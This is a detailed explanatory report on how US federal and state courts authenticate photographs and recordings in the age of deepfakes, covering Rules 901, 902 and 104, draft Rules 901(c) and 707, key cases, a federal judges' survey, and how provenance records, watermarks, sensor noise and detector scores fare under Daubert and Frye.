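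Both speakers had worked on the alternative to detection. Anderson's job includes content provenance and work with C2PA, and Norder has worked on Content Credentials and on watermarks for Meta's generated media. This work gives them first-hand knowledge of the problem and gives their employers an interest in persuading courts to rely on labels. Brinsa considers their warning honest but regards it as a prediction rather than proof.

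The panel also included Farid, V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University and James Horan of NIST, along with a digital forensics expert witness and a litigation support specialist from the federal defender system. Brinsa notes that press coverage focused on the industry warning, but his own account also omits the researchers' remarks, so it is unclear whether they agreed with Anderson that detection has no future. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reported in June that the spread of AI fakes had left Farid doubting his own abilities. An expert's doubts about his ability to spot fakes by eye are consistent with Norder's claim, but they are not evidence for Anderson's much broader claim about every scientific method.

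## What must a party show before a court admits a recording?

US federal courts require little evidence before they admit a recording, even though people and software both make many mistakes about synthetic media. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item (the proponent) must produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the proponent claims it is. A judge who doubts a recording should still admit it if a reasonable jury could find it genuine. The jury then hears from the party disputing it (the opponent) and decides how much weight to give it.

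### The judge's question and the jury's question

Rule 104 divides factual questions between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides most questions of admissibility, such as whether an expert is qualified, and must find the necessary facts more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. Rule 104(b) covers facts on which an item's relevance depends. The collision photograph is relevant only if it shows the collision, so its authenticity falls under Rule 104(b), and the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find it genuine.

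If the judge has heard both sides and thinks there is a 40% chance that the photograph is genuine, the judge would exclude it under the 104(a) standard. Under 104(b) the judge would normally admit it, because a reasonable juror who trusted the driver more might put the chance at 60%.

The Supreme Court settled the standards for Rules 104(a) and 104(b) in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) and *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), but Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes courts that still apply the wrong one. The committee, which Furman chairs, has proposed amendments that would write the preponderance standard into Rule 104(a) and simplify 104(b). They would probably not make recordings harder to admit, since the new sentence in 104(a) does not apply where another rule sets its own standard, as Rule 901(a) does. The public can comment on the amendments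 until 15 February 2027 (U.S. Courts, *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms*, 2026).

### Common ways to authenticate a recording

Rule 901(b) lists examples of sufficient evidence, and Rule 902 lists items that need no supporting witness. The table shows the examples and items that matter most for recordings.

| Rule | What the proponent offers | What can go wrong |
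|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(1), witness with knowledge | The driver testifies that the photograph shows the crash | The witness may lie, or a good fake may fool them |
| 901(b)(4), distinctive characteristics | Details in the recording match known facts, such as the furniture in a room | A forger can copy the details from real pictures |
| 901(b)(5), opinion about a voice | Someone who knows the speaker identifies the voice | A cloned voice can fool friends and relatives |
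| 901(b)(9), process or system | Evidence that a system, such as a shop's security camera, gives accurate results | Someone may alter the file after the system saves it |
| 902(13), certified electronic record | A qualified person certifies in writing what a witness would say about the system | As for 901(b)(9) |
| 902(14), certified copy | A qualified person certifies that a copy matches the original data, usually by comparing hashes | The original may be a fake |

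A witness who saw the event can vouch for a recording without knowing how the camera works. If nobody saw it, as with a security camera in an empty shop, the party offering the recording can rely on the "silent witness" theory, which allows evidence about the recording system to take the place of an eyewitness. Delfino explains in *Litigation Strategies for Deepfake Evidence* that this theory relaxes the need to account for everyone who handled the recording, but that many courts still want proof that nobody altered it. An opponent whose expert finds a problem in the metadata can therefore argue that the theory should not apply.

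Process evidence under Rule 901(b)(9) has become more important as machines produce more of the evidence in court, and law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing the provision. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* responds by studying how federal courts applied it between January 2020 and April 2026. The worry is that a jury might hear a machine's conclusions that have met only the low standard for authenticity, not the stricter test for expert evidence in Rule 702. The committee's draft Rule 707 would apply that stricter test to AI output that a party offers without an expert.

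### Can a signed provenance record authenticate itself?

Rule 902(14) is the federal rule closest to the cryptography in a provenance record. If an examiner copies the driver's phone and the hash of the copied photograph matches the hash of the original, the examiner can certify that the two are identical, and nobody needs to testify about the copying. Matching hashes don't show how the original was made. The proponent must give the other side written notice before trial and let it inspect the certificate and the data.

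A C2PA manifest resembles the evidence these rules cover, because its hard binding is a hash and a camera's manifest is a record an electronic system generated. But Rules 902(13) and 902(14) require a written certification from a qualified person, and a C2PA certificate authenticates only a signing key. A valid signature therefore cannot satisfy either rule by itself, although an engineer from the camera maker or a forensic examiner could supply the certification.

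Under 902(14), the examiner would certify that the file matches the data the camera signed, which is easy to check if the proponent still has the signed file. Under 902(13), the certifier would have to state that the signing system produces accurate results. No careful engineer could have certified that for the Nikon Z6 III's authenticity service after Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. Even a sound certificate establishes only authenticity. The committee points out in its draft note to Rule 707 that an opponent can still object that information certified under 902(13) is unreliable.

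A lawyer might also try Rule 902(7), which accepts trade labels that indicate an item's origin. A manifest from a camera company arguably fits the wording. But the rule's drafters were thinking of commercial labels, which they considered unlikely to be forged. A manifest is easy to forge with a homemade certificate, so a court would at least need to know that someone had checked the signature against a trust list.

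The May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) includes a memo by Daniel Capra, a law professor who drafts proposals as the committee's Reporter. The memo reviews seven recent cases involving claims of deepfakes, none of which was decided on the basis of a signed provenance record. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics expert whom Capra quotes, says that the vast majority of photographs submitted as evidence have no provenance data. For now, a party with a signed original would do best to call a witness who can explain the signature under Rule 901(b)(9), since such testimony easily meets the low standard and gives the jury a reason to believe the recording.

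### Fabrications that reached the courts

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing case from 2025, the plaintiffs offered videos of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with a genuine video of the same person and found that the accent, pauses and facial expressions differed. The figure in the videos spoke in a monotone, and its mouth movements did not match the words. In another exhibit, a man in colour stood against a black-and-white background from a doorbell camera. According to an NBC News report that Capra quotes, one video's metadata listed an iPhone 6, although the plaintiffs' account required a much newer phone.

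The judge dismissed the case as a punishment. Capra calls the fakes some of the worst ever made, so the case shows little about how courts would handle convincing ones. The judge remained suspicious of other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them.

A far more serious fabrication came to light in *United States v. Hernandez*, a federal case in Texas. An informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led a grand jury to indict an innocent person. The government later had the case against that person dismissed without explaining why. The details emerged in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa notes that nobody has established that generative AI produced the material, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination exposed it.

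Stricter rules of authentication would not have prevented that indictment. The federal evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not apply to grand juries, so nobody had to authenticate the recordings before the jurors saw them. The case is strong evidence that fabricated recordings can harm innocent people, but a poor argument for changing Rule 901. It better supports having prosecutors examine an informant's device before they rely on its recordings.

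### Deepfake claims that failed

In the other cases Capra reviewed, the opponent usually had little or no evidence of fabrication. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa prosecution for sexual abuse, the defendant argued that a video of the abuse might be a deepfake. The appeals court found that circumstantial evidence had authenticated the video and that the defendant had pointed to no evidence for his theory. It also treated the possibility of a deepfake as a question of weight rather than admissibility, and the defendant had been free to tell the jury at trial that the video was fake.

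In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a plaintiff who had been in a fight with security staff at a Las Vegas casino claimed that someone had inserted words he never spoke into the recordings. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance footage. The police department's systems administrator swore that the department could not add audio or video, and the casino's owner supplied a forensic analyst's report. The judge watched the footage and found no sign of alteration. The plaintiff offered nothing in reply. Because he was seeking a penalty for destroyed or altered evidence, he had to prove his claim by a preponderance of the evidence. The ruling therefore does not show what would have happened in an ordinary dispute about admissibility.

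In *United States v. Martinez*, a defendant in California asked to inspect the government's wiretap equipment, claiming that recordings were altered or AI-made. The judge refused, reasoning that the government could authenticate the recordings as the output of a system under Rule 901(b)(9) and that the defendant could make his arguments to the jury. Capra considers this less than ideal because it lets an unsupported claim of fakery reach the jury.

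*Burnley v. Valentin*, a Virginia dispute over a settlement, depended on a recorded phone call. Passages of the ruling in EDRM's *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (2026) show that Burnley, the first-named party, challenged the recording. Capra instead describes the defendant as the party who called it a deepfake. Burnley argued that federal law requires complete records of everyone who had access to the recording, and the court replied that chain of custody is not an "iron-clad requirement". After a hearing, the court accepted the recording based on evidence from someone who knew the speaker's voice.

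That result follows from the current rules, but *Burnley* also shows their weakness. The same testimony would have been enough to admit a voice clone that could fool people who knew the speaker. Delfino (2025), who proposed a deepfake rule to the committee, argues more generally that witness testimony and metadata checks may fail to detect AI manipulation.

### The New York case

New York's highest court reached the opposite result in *Matter of M.S.*, which it decided by four votes to three on 17 February 2026. New York has its own law of evidence, so the federal rules did not bind the court. In a family case, one side offered videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority held that nobody had properly authenticated them. It noted that someone with technical skills had had custody of the videos, and that the matching details of the home did not prove the events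 were real, because deepfakes often start from real pictures of real places.

The majority was right about the details. If a forger has photographs of a room, a fake video will show the right furniture almost as often as a genuine one, so the likelihood ratio for the match is close to 1. Matching details are much stronger evidence of authenticity when the suspected forger could not have known them. Technical skill shows only that a person might have been able to make a fake, as many people now can.

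Judge Singas, in dissent, warned that the majority had changed the law of authentication without saying what a proponent must now do when an opponent merely says "deepfake". Singas cited courts in other states that do not require a proponent to rule out every possibility of fakery, including Maryland's in *Mooney v. State* (2024), and quoted with approval the federal committee's draft Rule 901(c), which would put the initial burden on the opponent. Judge Troutman, also dissenting, asked how anyone could answer an unsupported accusation if circumstantial evidence no longer counted.

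### How draft Rule 901(c) would work

The draft would add a two-step procedure for claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item.

1. The opponent presents evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. This is the same low standard that a proponent has to meet today, and a bare claim of "deepfake" does not meet it.
2. If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The judge now decides the question under Rule 104(a), and the example photograph with a 40% chance of being genuine would stay out.

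The ordinary rules apply if the opponent fails at the first step. If the proponent succeeds at the second, the opponent can still attack the recording in front of the jury.

According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge, the easiest method of authentication, would not ordinarily be enough at the second step, because a convincing fake can mislead the witness too. The driver would probably need something more, such as the native file, an examination of the phone, the Reference Image or a matching police report. The rule would also apply to items under Rule 902, so a certificate would no longer settle authenticity once an opponent had made a credible challenge.

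The opponent would normally have to give the other parties reasonable notice before trial. In September, Capra added an exception for deepfakes offered to prove that they are deepfakes. The Justice Department had worried in May that defendants in child exploitation cases might use the rule to exclude AI-generated images that were part of the crime.

The draft covers only generative AI. Capra adopted this limit at Delfino's urging, so that ordinary sharpening or transcription software would not trigger the procedure. A fake made by splicing two recordings by hand would face only the present low standard. Capra accepts that gap, reasoning that standard tools detect older kinds of forgery more easily.

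### Eight signs of fabrication

Brinsa reports that a memo by Capra, dated 15 September 2026, suggested eight facts that could help an opponent with the first step. The table pairs each fact with innocent explanations, many of them described in earlier sections.

| Fact | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Missing or anomalous metadata | Platforms and messaging apps remove it |
| Inconsistent timestamps | A wrong clock, a change of time zone or a later export |
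| Unexplained edits or compression artifacts | Every platform recompresses uploads, and phones process pictures automatically |
| No native file when a party offers a derivative | Someone lost or replaced the phone |
| Gaps in custody that allowed tampering | Few people keep a log of who has handled their phone |
| Audio or synchronisation glitches | Wireless microphones and streaming software cause delays |
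| The proponent is known to use generative AI tools | So do many honest people |
| Independent evidence contradicts the item | The other evidence may be mistaken |

Brinsa observes that at most two of the eight facts concern what a person can see or hear in the recording, and the rest concern its history and surroundings. That emphasis is sensible because people are bad at judging media by eye. But several of the facts are too common among genuine files to be strong evidence on their own. For instance, most of the news-site images that IPTC sampled had no embedded metadata.

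Missing metadata counts for much more if the driver swears that the file came straight from the phone's camera. If judges treated any one of the eight facts as enough, they would send most forwarded recordings to the second step, which would have much the same effect as the New York ruling. The last fact is usually the most useful, because good evidence that a person was in another city would be rare if the recording were genuine.

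### What federal judges have seen

To find out whether a new rule was needed, the committee asked the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research agency, to survey federal trial judges in January 2026. The Center's report is in the same agenda book as Capra's April memo. Of the judges invited, 931 (45%) responded, and 15 said that a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or sound recording as a deepfake. In 2024 and 2025, ten of them had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, which makes 24 to 28 in total. Most were in civil cases.

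| | Judges who had seen a challenge | Judges who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Did require, or would require, an initial showing | 8 of 17 | 745 of 905 (82%) |
| Want the rules to address deepfake challenges | 5 of 15 | 487 of 889 (55%) |

The first cell includes two judges who did not say whether they had seen a challenge. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes that an unsupported deepfake objection would fail in most federal courtrooms. The answers about hypothetical cases support this, but about half of the judges who had seen a challenge had required no initial showing. The sample is too small to show that experience changes judges' minds.

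Judges also disagreed about what an initial showing should be. Of the 679 who described one, 42% wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35% would accept a reasoned argument, and only 3% asked for an expert. The draft rule requires evidence, so it would be stricter than the standard a third of these judges described.

More than half of the judges invited did not answer, and those who had seen a challenge may have been more likely to respond. If none of the judges who didn't answer had seen one, the share would fall from 1.6% to about 0.7%. The researchers could trace only four of the cases. One of those, *United States v. Sheffler*, concerned an enlarged clip of a genuine exhibit. In another, the court did not rule on the merits because the expert's report was late.

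The survey could also have missed a lot, including every fake that nobody questioned. Some disputes never reached the written record, and the researchers learned about *Hernandez* only because a judge mentioned it. The survey did not cover state courts, which handle most family cases, and a Virginia judge cited by Brinsa has called family cases a hotbed of fabricated images. The survey is therefore good evidence that federal judges rarely hear deepfake challenges, but weak evidence about how many fakes reach court.

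### The arguments over a new rule

Capra argues for Rule 901(c) mainly because, under the present rule, a proponent can get a recording admitted with one witness who believes it is genuine, however strong the opponent's evidence that it is fake. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, urged the committee to address deepfakes, warning that someone could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent person at a crime scene.

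Capra also expects judges to become better than jurors at identifying fakes, since they will see more of them. That is doubtful if it means judging by eye. The abstract on Legal Theory Blog describes the existing rules as resting on an unstated premise that people can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough, and the study found that legal training did not help. Judges have other advantages. Under Rule 104(a), a judge can consider evidence that a jury may not hear, and can examine the dispute before trial, when there is still time to inspect a phone and to exclude a fake before jurors see it.

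Ed Cheng, a law professor, argues in an essay reproduced by Capra that the current rules can handle fake recordings. He expects that if fakes become common, jurors will stop trusting recordings on their own and will ask whether they trust the person who presents them. Cheng compares recordings with eyewitness identification, which jurors also tend to overrate. Courts generally deal with that problem through cross-examination and experts instead of special rules. Capra answers that jurors would be fooled for a long time before their expectations adjusted, and that general distrust would apply equally to genuine and fake recordings.

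Capra's second reply is stronger. A juror who trusts all video less is no better at spotting a fake and will also discount genuine footage. The eyewitness comparison is not very reassuring either, since mistaken identifications have contributed to many wrongful convictions. Cheng is right, though, that a proponent whose recording has no checkable history depends on their own credibility, and a new rule cannot change that. Under draft Rule 901(c), some honest people with genuine recordings but no original file would be unable to use them as evidence.

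The Justice Department told the committee in May that the existing rules were adequate and the draft was not ready. It predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, because defendants do not want to reveal their trial strategy. One committee member thought that the defence was more likely than the government to offer a fake, and that the draft would create an imbalance between the two sides. The member also argued that a rule could wait for real examples, since offering fabricated evidence is already a crime. That law did not deter the Texas informant, but the committee had few examples of judges admitting fakes at trial.

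Erica Yew, a California judge, has raised a different concern, that deepfakes might in practice shift the burden of proof and make defendants prove that a video is false. The draft's first step would require a defendant who challenges the prosecution's video to produce some evidence that it is false, but not to prove it. The prosecution would still have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

In May, the committee decided that an amendment was not warranted "at least for now" and kept the draft ready in case that changed. It planned to consult technical experts in the autumn, which led to the Boston panel of 15 October. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, proposed that the meeting consider whether the two AI rules were necessary and how to keep them workable.

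Brinsa wrote five days after the meeting that the committee had still not approved the draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. Capra had calculated that the rule could take effect in December 2028 if it was approved for public comment in spring 2026. Because the committee missed that date, the rule could hardly take effect before December 2029, so federal courts will have to decide these disputes under the existing rules for several years.

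### The liar's dividend in court

Draft Rule 901(c) is meant to keep fakes out and to stop parties from attacking genuine recordings without evidence. It does not stop a lawyer from telling jurors that nobody can trust video any more. The draft note leaves that to judges' existing powers. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger of confusing the jury substantially outweighs its value. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

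Judges can also control what lawyers say. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a New York court set aside a judgment for the defendant because defence counsel had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Such remedies are burdensome, because a new trial means hearing the witnesses again. They also have no effect on a juror who was suspicious of video before the trial.

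Judges in *Amyda* and *Martinez* left defendants free to argue to the jury that a recording might be fabricated. Allowing that argument does less harm when the defendant can point to something specific, such as a missing native file that the police should have kept, than when its only basis is that the technology to fabricate recordings exists. A judge can distinguish the two situations by asking what in the case suggests fabrication, without deciding whether the recording is genuine.

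The Canadian Judicial Council has advised judges to take much the same approach. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises its guidance, which is not binding and creates no new law. The Council warns that a party may present a fake as genuine or dismiss a genuine item as fake, and it calls the second the "deepfake defence". Judges should decide such a claim on the rest of the evidence, without accepting it merely because the technology exists or dismissing it without consideration.

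Canada's threshold for admitting electronic documents is about as low as the American one. The Canada Evidence Act requires the proponent to offer evidence capable of supporting a finding that the document is what it purports to be. The Council's guidance adds no second step like the one in draft Rule 901(c). It cites two 2025 decisions of the Ontario Court of Justice, *R. v. Medow* and *R. v. Cheng*. In *Medow*, the court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage. The Ontario Court of Justice sits without juries, so the judge who admits a recording also decides how much weight to give it.

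## Would a watermark reading or a detector's score pass as expert evidence?

The driver only has to show a US federal judge that a reasonable jury could find the collision photograph genuine to get it admitted. If the opponent calls an expert to testify that a detector rated the photograph "86% likely fake", that testimony has to pass a stricter test. The judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's method is reliable before the jury can hear the score. The driver's own expert on signatures, watermarks or sensor noise has to pass the same test.

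### Rule 702, Daubert and Frye

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Besides showing that the witness is qualified, the party calling an expert must establish four things:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- The testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

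A 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule. Furman explains that many courts and litigants had been treating the rule's requirements as questions of weight for the jury. A lawyer with an untested detector can therefore no longer answer a challenge by saying that the jury can judge its reliability. The last requirement often matters most for media forensics, because a method that works well on fresh camera files may be unreliable on a screenshot.

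The usual guide to reliability comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether a method has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. The factors are flexible, so a method can fail one and still be admitted. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to technical experts who are not scientists.

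Some states, including California, Illinois, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington, use versions of an older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). Under *Frye*, courts mainly ask whether the relevant experts generally accept a new method. A new detector with excellent test results might pass under *Daubert* but fail under *Frye* because few examiners have used it. An established technique whose error rate has risen could still pass under *Frye* if experts still accept it, yet fail under *Daubert*.

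### Why an authentic printout can be unreliable

Suppose the opponent has no expert, uploads the collision photograph to a detection website, prints the result and testifies about doing so. The printout is authentic because it is the website's answer about this photograph, as the opponent claims. But its authenticity doesn't establish that the answer is correct, and nobody in the courtroom can explain how the website reached it.

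A written certificate under Rule 902(13) covers only authenticity, so it also does not settle whether a reading or score passes as expert evidence. Rule 901(b)(9) calls for evidence that a system "produces an accurate result", but the party offering the output need only give a jury enough evidence to find that it does.

Rule 702 applies to a witness who testifies as an expert, so it clearly covers an examiner who relies on a detector. It is less clear whether the rule covers a printout, or a technician who merely "pressed the button", as in Furman's example of facial recognition. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on specialised knowledge, which should exclude some of this evidence. But a technician who repeats a machine's conclusion can claim not to be giving an opinion.

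### Draft Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. The May 2026 revision covers AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness. The party would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements and give reasonable notice. It would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system produced the result, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The rule would not apply to facts so well established that judges may accept them without evidence, such as distances on Google Maps.

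The draft uses the definition of artificial intelligence in a 2020 federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. That definition almost certainly includes a learned detector and probably includes a neural network that decodes watermarks. It probably excludes software that checks a digital signature, because that software performs a fixed calculation.

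The draft committee note, which guides judges in applying the rule, lists several checks. The table applies them to a detector's score for the collision photograph.

| Check in the draft note | What the party offering the score would need |
|---|---|
| Training data represent the population in the case | A detector trained on phone pictures of streets, not just on portraits |
| Validation in sufficiently similar circumstances | Tests on known real and fake pictures with the same history of resizing and compression |
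| Records and reproducibility | A log of the software version and settings, and a way to run that version again |
| Independent evaluation and access | Tests by people outside the company, and a licence that lets the opponent's expert run the detector |
| Information for the opponent | An account of how and why the detector works, comparable to a human expert's disclosures |

The note advises judges to exclude a result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. An expert could overcome this by explaining how the developers trained the system and producing validation studies that show a low error rate. Learned detectors need this exception because their scores depend on thousands of measurements with no simple meaning. The note also suggests warning jurors that a result is not reliable just because a machine produced it.

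### The dispute over Rule 707

The committee received 59 written comments on the published version. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought its term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad, and the committee replaced it.

Williams (2026), in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, reports the Justice Department's view that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the new Rule 707 addresses speculative needs. In May the department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, added that Rule 707 might apply to established courtroom technologies that use some AI, and that its exception for well-established facts is too subjective to protect them. She preferred no Rule 707 and argued that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence.

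A witness in a January hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026) searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. This supports the claim that such attempts are rare, but the search misses evidence that nobody challenged, and a detector's score need not come from generative AI. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders already see AI conclusions offered without experts. Owens distinguished software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that infers relationships from those contents. By the same reasoning, a printout of a photograph's metadata is much less worrying than a printout of a program's classification of the photograph as fake.

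Supporters include the American College of Trial Lawyers. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI outputs often function as expert testimony and should meet the *Daubert* standard. Others feared that the rule would let parties introduce AI evidence without experts. Law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She told the committee that a judge can now admit an analytical conclusion from phone software through an ordinary witness, with no Rule 702 scrutiny. The supporters read the present rules more accurately, because Rule 702 regulates witnesses and a printout is not a witness. The department's better point is that few documented cases show harm from this gap.

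Law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes another remedy in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and Bellin would also bar them from repeating an AI system's output. The opponent could not simply repeat the detection website's answer. The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. A judge would learn more about a detector from validation tests than from the exceptions to the hearsay rule, which courts developed for human speakers.

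In May the committee decided to study the revised draft further instead of publishing it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule, in any form, was more than three years from taking effect. The Boston meeting of 15 October does not seem to have revived it. Law360 attributes the wider deadlock to worries about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Ontario is moving faster. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and that the text is expected in November.

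### State v. Puloka and other rulings

No US court appears to have decided whether a deepfake detector's score or a watermark reading meets Rule 702. The closest case is *State v. Puloka*, a 2024 murder case in Washington State. Joshua Puloka, accused of killing three people outside a bar near Seattle, claimed self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show jurors a bystander's phone video that a videographer had sharpened with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program.

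The prosecution's forensic video analyst testified that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original and that the program had added and removed information. The videographer had no forensic training and did not know which videos the developers had used to train the program. The judge applied *Frye* and found that forensic video analysts did not accept the method. He also found that the enhanced video would confuse jurors and could lead to a trial within a trial about the software, and he excluded it.

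*Puloka* is one trial judge's ruling about software that changed an exhibit. A detector doesn't change the exhibit, so it cannot show the jury invented pixels. But most of the defence's failures would hurt a party offering a detector's score just as much: a proprietary method, unknown training data, and a witness who could operate the program but not explain it.

Reproducibility was a problem in *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute. An expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check a damages calculation but could not recall the prompts. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. The court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that courts should hold a *Frye* hearing before admitting it.

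Courts have more experience with sensor noise. In *United States v. Railey* (2011), a federal court in Alabama admitted a sensor-pattern comparison after a *Daubert* hearing. That ruling came long before researchers found high rates of false matches between phones of the same model, so it offers little support for a match to a recent phone.

### The four findings compared

An expert can base either a modest or an ambitious opinion on the same result, and a judge may admit only the modest one. The table shows how each finding would probably fare under the *Daubert* factors.

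| Factor | Valid provenance record | Watermark match | Sensor-pattern match | Learned detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Passes for the signature; untested for the truth of the scene | Passes for marks with public decoders; weaker for SynthID | Passes for older cameras | Tested, often with poor results on shared files |
| Peer review and publication | Passes for the cryptography | Passes for many research marks | Passes | Passes for many research programs; often fails for commercial ones |
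| Known error rate | Negligible for the signature; unknown for false scenes | Measurable for chance matches; unknown for forgeries | Known for older cameras; high on some newer ones | Changes with the generator and the file's history |
| Standards | Passes, though validators differ | Weak, since each system has its own threshold | Partial, with a common threshold that fails on some models | Weak, with no common threshold or scale |
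| General acceptance | Strong for signatures; untested for C2PA in court | Untested | Strong for older cameras; doubtful for some newer ones | Probably fails |

### A valid provenance record

An engineer could safely testify that the bytes covered by a file's digital signature have not changed since someone signed them with a particular key. Cryptographers have tested the underlying methods for decades, and the opposing party can repeat the check on an isolated computer. With the SHA-256 hash, a random alteration has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of leaving the hash unchanged. A certificate under Rule 902(14) might make the expert unnecessary.

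That tiny probability doesn't measure how often the larger opinion, that a camera recorded a real collision, is wrong. Nobody has measured that error rate, but the Nikon Z6 III showed that it is not zero. A careful expert would keep the two opinions separate and state which trust list the validator used and whether it checked for revocation. If the camera has a known flaw, the expert would also need evidence that nobody exploited the flaw on this file.

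### A watermark match

Readings of watermarks with public code, such as Meta's Pixel Seal, are easier to defend than SynthID readings because the opposing side can repeat them. An examiner who uses Google's public detector can testify that it reported a watermark, but cannot vouch for the decoder or its threshold. A Google engineer could explain both, but the court would then depend largely on Google's own tests.

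The opponent's access could become the decisive issue. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court let a defendant's experts examine the source code of a DNA analysis program under a protective order. A judge could treat SynthID's decoder similarly, although Google would object that disclosure helps attackers. Opposing experts could also test the detector without seeing inside it, by submitting pictures that they know to be unmarked. If none produces a match, a standard approximation gives the highest plausible rate of false matches:

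**upper limit at 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ number of unmarked pictures tested**

If a test of 3,000 pictures produced no false match, the upper limit on the false-match rate would be about 0.1%. The pictures would need the same compression history as the exhibit, and Google would have to permit that many queries. The test would not measure the risk that somebody forged a mark on this particular photograph. The parties would have to argue that risk from the circumstances.

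A reliable match supports the opinion that "a system that uses SynthID processed this file or an earlier version of it," but not that "AI generated this collision," as the driver's use of Clean Up shows. If an expert offers the failure to find a mark as proof that a camera took the picture, that opinion should fail the requirement that testimony help the jury.

### A sensor-pattern match

Sensor noise analysis has the strongest case for passing as expert evidence when the picture comes from an older camera, because researchers have measured its errors in a very large test and examiners commonly use the same score threshold. An expert can also explain it to a layperson by comparing the noise to a scratch that the device leaves on every picture.

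For a newer device, a judge should ask for tests on the same model, software version and camera mode. If the examiner compares the suspect phone's pattern with 300 pictures from other phones of that model and finds no false match, the formula above gives an upper limit of about 1% on the false-match rate. That limit is less certain if several pictures come from each phone, because the errors may cluster on a few phones. The method cannot tell one camera from another on some models, such as the Fujifilm X-T30. For those models, a judge should exclude the opinion that a particular camera took the picture, even though the method has passed *Daubert* before. A *Frye* court that looked only at the method's reputation might miss this problem.

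### A detector's score

A finding of "86% likely fake" is the hardest to defend, partly because the number may not be a probability. The share of files with that score that are actually fake could be higher or lower than 86%. The developer would have to check this on files of known origin, a process called calibration, and the result would hold only for a similar mix of files.

Suppose the developer calibrated the detector's scores properly on a collection in which half the files were fake. A score of 86% then means a likelihood ratio of 86 ÷ 14, or about 6. If only one exhibit in a hundred like this one is fake, the odds after the score are about 6 to 99, a probability of roughly 6%. An expert who tells jurors that the photograph is 86% likely to be fake has therefore assumed even odds before the test. That assumption is for the jury to make, and it may be badly wrong. If validation on similar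 files supports the figure, the expert could instead testify that the score is about six times as probable for a fake as for a genuine photograph.

That validation is usually missing. Companies also update their products, so the version that scored an exhibit may no longer exist by the time of trial. The programs that did best on circulated news images were general-purpose AI models, which are hard to defend in court because the same question can produce different answers, as happened with Copilot in *Weber*.

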